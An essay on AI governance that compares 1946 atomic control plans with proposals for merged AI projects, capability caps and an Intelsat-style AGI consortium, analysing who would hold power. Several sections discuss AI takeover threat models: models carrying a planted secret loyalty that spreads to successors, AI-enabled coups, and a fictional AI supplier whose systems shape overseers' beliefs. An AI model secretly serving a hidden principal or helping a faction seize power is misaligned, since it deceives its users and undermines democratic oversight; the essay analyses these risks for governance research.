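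Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under it, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would see that countries kept the agreement. According to *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a July 1946 newspaper report, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

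Each proposal asked the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch wanted controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before strong controls existed. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, and the arms race continued.

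Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined": several causes could each have produced it. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, American officials had given up whatever hope they had of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union, too, was more interested in bad publicity for the United States and information about its bomb than in an agreement. This makes it hard to blame the failure on the monopoly itself. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) argues that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than a limited enforcement agency. That may be true, but the limited agency wasn't acceptable in the 1940s either.

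### How inspection became the rule

In June 1947 the Soviet Union made a second offer, which the United Nations recorded as *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947). Countries would keep their own mines and plants, and an international commission would inspect them. The Western majority rejected the offer as too weak. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that it was very similar to the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

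The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons run their own reactors and enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects them to check that no material goes into bombs. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to operate. No international authority owns the dangerous plants, and dozens of countries have used nuclear energy without building weapons.

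The 1946 consultants were therefore too pessimistic about inspection, though not entirely wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking what Iraq declared. Later rules gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted those rules.

More importantly, inspection under the treaty didn't end the race that worried the consultants. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons and built thousands more. Inspection succeeded mostly among countries that had agreed not to compete, while the two leaders needed separate treaties with each other. This history supports using inspectors to keep other countries below a limit on AI, but it gives much less support to the idea that the United States and China would let a common body decide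 which of them may go further.

### Uranium, chips and methods

The consultants thought control was possible because atomic energy depended on uranium, which is found in useful quantities in relatively few places. They wrote that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been produced from clay or iron. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, also describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific, unevenly distributed materials. Advanced chips resemble uranium because few factories can make them, but methods are more like clay. An inspector can count chips without seeing how a developer uses them, while an approval body has to ask about the methods.

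Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, the technology already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to picture than a bombed city. They also expect AI accidents to be harder to prevent than nuclear ones. These differences make a new Atomic Development Authority harder to set up. They add that the 1940s are a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the way officials reasoned and negotiated is better evidence than the outcome itself.

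In one respect, the leader in AI would have less to give up than the United States did in 1946. American experts then expected their nuclear monopoly to last between five and twenty years, whereas Amodei measures the American lead over China in AI in months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal for international ownership and applies it to AI. But with a short lead, the leader would also lose less by showing its methods to an approval body, and that would leave the projects separate.

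## What power does each arrangement concentrate, and in whose hands?

Separate AI projects can watch each other, but that ends if a country merges them. The few people who run the merged project then control the most capable AI in the country, and perhaps in the world. A shared cap on capability gives nobody such a system, but a few officials must have the power to refuse training runs and switch off chips.

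### What a merger takes away

Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project with several competing ones. Their best guess is that merging the competing projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but they think nobody should be confident that merging would be good.

A merged project would have more money and chips than any company it replaced, and fewer outsiders could catch it misbehaving. If a company today trained its chatbot to favour certain politicians, engineers at rival companies could detect the bias and would have a motive to publicise it. After a merger, those engineers would work for the project. Journalists and academics could still ask questions, but they would have no comparable model and wouldn't know how the project trains its own.

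People outside the project would probably also get worse AI, since a monopolist can keep its best system to itself for a year without losing a customer. Hadshar and Davidson are mainly concerned with future systems much more powerful than chatbots. If the project alone could use an AI that plans election campaigns better than any human team, everyone else would lose influence, even if they still had excellent chatbots.

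A single project would also grow closer to the government. A US president can't work closely with the heads of six AI companies but could with the head of one. The project would gain access to the state's money and authority, and the two would become less independent of each other. A president who wanted to misuse AI would need to win over one organisation instead of several.

The most alarming possibility is that an AI system has a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to work for its users while quietly serving someone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how such a loyalty could spread. Someone plants it in one model, that model helps build the next, and eventually systems with the same loyalty are working in ministries and the armed forces. Because finding it takes technical skill and access, Hadshar and Davidson expect it to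 be easier to hide when there is only one project. *AI-enabled coups* points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. AI systems with a secret loyalty would take part even where human soldiers might refuse.

80,000 Hours illustrates these dangers with an invented story. In 2029 the American government merges all AI development under an Oversight Council. The leading company, Apex, gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the president's proposal fails. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows why counting seats is not enough to judge who holds power. Apex gets its way without breaking the voting rules because its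 systems have already shaped what the other members believe.

All these arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has yet merged the frontier companies. They also assume that separate companies would stay independent, which they might not. Belfield, who favours an allied partnership, concedes that it would concentrate power, but says the field is already very concentrated and the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

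### Could the first project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this reasoning much further. If researchers learn how to make AI follow instructions reliably, the first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions count when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. The board itself would choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing the model.

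The argument holds only if AI progress becomes very fast, stays fast, and happens mostly inside one project. If the project still needed outside suppliers, or if rivals caught up within months, other governments would have time to respond. Forethought treats such fast, concentrated progress as one of several possibilities, including one in which not much changes.

Of the project's possible owners, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. No higher authority could do this to a national project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got a copy of the model. Outsiders would find it even harder to resist a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies, which would have the best internal checks because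 its members could oppose any one of them that turned authoritarian.

Forethought uses a rough calculation to defend leaving most countries out. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by a factor of a hundred million. Moving from a coalition of democracies to the whole world increases it by a factor of only about ten. This seems too generous to the coalition, because governments rather than citizens would vote on the project's decisions, and one government would hold most of the votes.

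### Who wins a vote in Intelsat for AGI?

Forethought's plan for a project modelled on the Intelsat satellite consortium would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the project's limits, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote.

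Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have even if every other country objected. Major decisions, including which principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

The United States can block any major decision, because the others have at most 48 per cent of the votes. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points and the support of at least five other founders. All nine founders together have 67 per cent, which is just enough. Any four founders can also block a decision, even if they hold only about 7 per cent of the shares between them, so four allies could stop the release of a model they thought was dangerous.

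This is a much stronger protection than an ordinary majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine leaders independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to use the project to become a dictator. The chance that at least six do is about one in 16,000. For anything the United States can decide alone, the chance is still one in ten. The protection therefore depends on which decisions are on the list. Starting a training run isn't on it, so the United States could presumably order one by itself, within a safety policy that two thirds of the votes must approve.

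If companies buy the whole 23 per cent of shares that carry no votes, and only voting shares count, the American 52 per cent becomes 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States would then have two thirds of the votes on its own. It could also start in that position, because the project would sell the non-voting shares in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote.

| Which shares count | American share of votes | What the United States needs to reach two thirds |
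|---|---|---|
| All shares vote | 52% | 14.7 more points, from any countries |
| Companies hold 23 points, and only voting shares count | 67.5% | Nobody else |
| Companies hold 23 points, the 10 points for outside countries carry no votes, and only voting shares count | 77.6% | Nobody else |
| Companies hold 23 points, the 10 points for outside countries carry no votes, but a major decision needs two thirds of all shares | 52% | Practically every other founder |

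In the main plan, the United States would still need the support of five other founders in every row. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so who holds power could depend on one clause about how to count shares. In the second and third rows, the United States could rewrite the AI's principles or amend the treaty without any allies. In the last row, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point, including the Netherlands, would have a veto.

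### What stops the project from discarding its safeguards?

Hadshar and Davidson say they haven't seen a plan that is nearly robust enough, because a very powerful project could ignore its checks and balances. 80,000 Hours has the same worry about powerful people in general. A safeguard is more convincing if someone outside the project still has something the project needs, so each safeguard should be tested for this.

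**Market access.** Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell them, which would spread the benefits. But these companies would depend on the project for every new model and would have little to withhold in return. If the project cut them off, they could lobby and sue. They would be in a stronger position if they had copies of the weights. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a similar arrangement for a market with one dominant company, which would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, buyers would be about ten months behind. They could also keep using the weights they had bought if the company later stopped selling to them.

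**Split weights.** In the Intelsat plan, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decode a model. The United States and its four intelligence partners make five, so they would need one more country. This protects a stored model well, but the project has to decode the model to use it, and half of the project's chips would be on American soil. Once it is decoded, the protection depends on hardware that can run the model without letting the building's owner copy it.

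**Shared kill switches.** Any one of nine governments, or a hacker who got into its systems, could turn off the best AI in the world. This is a separate risk from the host government disconnecting the switch. If hospitals and power grids relied on that AI, a government might threaten to use the switch to win an unrelated dispute, or might never dare to use it, even against a real takeover.

**Time limits.** The Intelsat plan would expire five years after AGI at the latest, and members would then agree on a permanent arrangement. This worked for the original satellite organization. The United States began in 1964 with about 61 per cent of Intelsat's shares, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes. But the United States needed other countries to use the satellites and couldn't use a telephone network to coerce them. A government that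 controls superintelligence might need nothing from its partners. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, a negotiation five years after AGI is far too late, and a deadline before AGI would give the partners more bargaining power.

These safeguards would work best early on, while the project still needs chips, staff and allies. As AI does more of the project's work, the project will depend less on anyone who might object. The draft treaty would also forbid training the AI to be loyal to any single country or person. This protection could last longer, if it worked at all, because the systems themselves might refuse to help with a coup. Someone would have to check each model for such loyalties before it went into use, ideally auditors from outside the project with their own computers.

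### The power to refuse

A regulator has power over AI developers even if it builds no AI itself. Carlsmith finds this less worrying within a country, since governments already decide whether companies may sell drugs or fly aircraft. A recent American case shows how abruptly a government can use such power over AI.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration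 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government withdrew the order on 30 June after a review.

The order came from export control law and was not designed as a cap. Even so, officials could halt a company's best products in an evening without explaining why. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers could also turn to rivals, which they could not do if a single project were the only developer. A regulator with authority over every developer could do more harm than this order, for instance by holding back everyone except a favoured company. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make this harder.

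Regulators also need someone to tell them what is dangerous. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez warn that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies may be sincere about safety and still recommend rules that keep out competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez want publicly minded institutions that do frontier research themselves, with funding from governments, industry and charities. Such institutions could advise a regulator without owning the products it regulates, though they would need expensive chips and would have to hire staff who could earn far more elsewhere.

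### Chips, inspectors and researchers

An international cap needs stronger powers than a domestic one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let its Executive Council disable AI chips remotely if inspectors could not confirm what the chips were being used for. The United States and China would both have to agree, so together they could disable chips in a third country, such as Brazil, but neither could disable the other's without its consent.

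An inspection order also needs the votes of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection at home, while other countries could not. Once the council orders an inspection, a country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors to the suspected site. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power already lies, and the council could later admit others. It would still be an odd bargain for a small country, which would open its data centres to two foreign intelligence services and get no equivalent right in return.

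The treaty's interviews, job tracking and embedded auditors would intrude on individual researchers. How many people this affects depends on whom officials monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, 70,000 people at the leading conferences, and a few million to tens of millions of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the technical staff at the top companies would intrude on a small profession, but if better methods let a small team build something dangerous on ordinary computers, officials would have a reason to monitor many more people.

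Carlsmith worries more about monitoring research than about monitoring chips. He thinks governments would need an "extremely scary" surveillance system to be highly confident that no one was doing secret research. An authoritarian government could also accuse its critics of forbidden research. The treaty does include some protections. A researcher's own country could oversee interviews, reports would keep sensitive information confidential, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an end date. An end date is harder to reconcile with a long halt, because one government could restart the race by refusing to renew those powers.

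A cap can amount to a monopoly if one country imposes it on the rest. Carlsmith is especially concerned about plans in which a country or coalition uses AI to gain overwhelming military superiority and then enforces restraint on everyone else. The enforcer would then be able to build AI itself while refusing to let others do so.

### Low caps, high caps and the companies already ahead

Whether a cap protects the leading companies depends largely on its level. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Thousands of companies and quite a few universities could pay that. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, which only very rich companies and governments can afford. (These figures cover only the final run, so developing a model costs considerably more.)

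A low cap lets followers catch up with a leader that has reached the limit. A developer whose largest run is a hundredth of the cap, and who increases its compute fivefold a year, reaches the cap in just under three years. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would apply equally to a university and Google, but only Google could ever get near it. Unless the cap comes with public funding or cheap access to the results, it leaves the frontier to the few organizations that can pay for such large runs.

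MIRI's proposed treaty would let companies keep the models they already have above its limit. Those companies could then hold a permanent lead, with open competition only well below them. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring them to license their old models to competitors, which would not raise anyone's capability above that of the best existing models.

### Would an unrestrained race be worse?

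Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, including the centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would have control, with very little public oversight. Halting development would prevent anyone from gaining that power and give societies time to decide how to govern it.

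This is a good reply to someone who prefers an unregulated race. It assumes that somebody could control superintelligence, which MIRI doubts, but a reader who thinks control will be easy has more reason to fear those ten people. The reply is a weaker justification for the treaty's particular powers, because ordinary domestic regulation, or a cap without restrictions on research, would also take some power away from those individuals, with much less surveillance. The treaty would also give China's government a large role, possibly for decades, which may not reassure someone worried about authoritarian rule.

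Another objection is that a cap could erase democracies' lead. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead and everyone then stops at the same limit for five years, Chinese developers have time to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He doubts that permanent rule by an authoritarian state is unlikely enough, or enough better than extinction, for planners to ignore.

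A cap could in principle freeze everyone where they are, but a lead in methods is hard to preserve when the other side can study published research. Losing that lead matters less while the cap holds, because neither side can turn a lead into superintelligence. If the cap collapses, a democracy that would have started nine months ahead starts level with a government that may be able to mobilise its industry faster. A country in China's position would worry instead that without a cap, the United States might gain military supremacy. Carlsmith notes that this gives governments a reason to join even if they don't believe AI could escape human control.

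### Which concentrations could people undo?

At first, a government could undo a merger quite easily. American courts broke up AT&T in 1984, after it had dominated the telephone industry for most of a century. An AI project should be simpler to divide in one respect, because each new company could have a copy of the same model. But AT&T obeyed the courts because it had no way to resist them. An AI project's power grows with every model it builds, and if it reaches superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, nobody could break it up without its consent.

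A regulator's power to refuse doesn't grow in the same way. If it blocks training runs for ten years, it has no better AI at the end than at the beginning, so a parliament or a court can still overrule it, though neither may choose to. A 1946 American law that made certain nuclear information secret from the moment somebody thinks of it is still in force, as Scher and colleagues mention. The government also restricted the spread of encryption for decades before relaxing the rules in 1996. Officials may keep monitoring AI researchers long after the original danger has passed, and small countries that have given up their chips would struggle to leave the arrangement. People would at least have a chance of changing such rules. A lost technological lead is harder to recover, because a competitor keeps what it has learned after the cap is repealed.

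An unregulated market of a few companies also concentrates power, and nobody votes on how. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected partners privileged access to its Mythos model in order to defend important computer systems. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, these partners include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. There are sensible reasons for choosing them first, but a private company made the choice, and it didn't need a monopoly to do so. Customers who dislike such choices can still turn to rival developers, as long as those rivals are only a few months behind.

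Rivals may not stay that close. Hadshar and Davidson don't think rising costs must lead to a monopoly, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second company can share the revenue and still make a profit. They are more concerned that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the others. An unregulated race could then end in a monopoly without any of the votes, split weights or time limits that designers of official projects propose. Even the flawed voting rule in Intelsat for AGI looks better than that. A shared cap on automating AI research would keep the leading company from pulling away, but it would give the state more power over all the companies.
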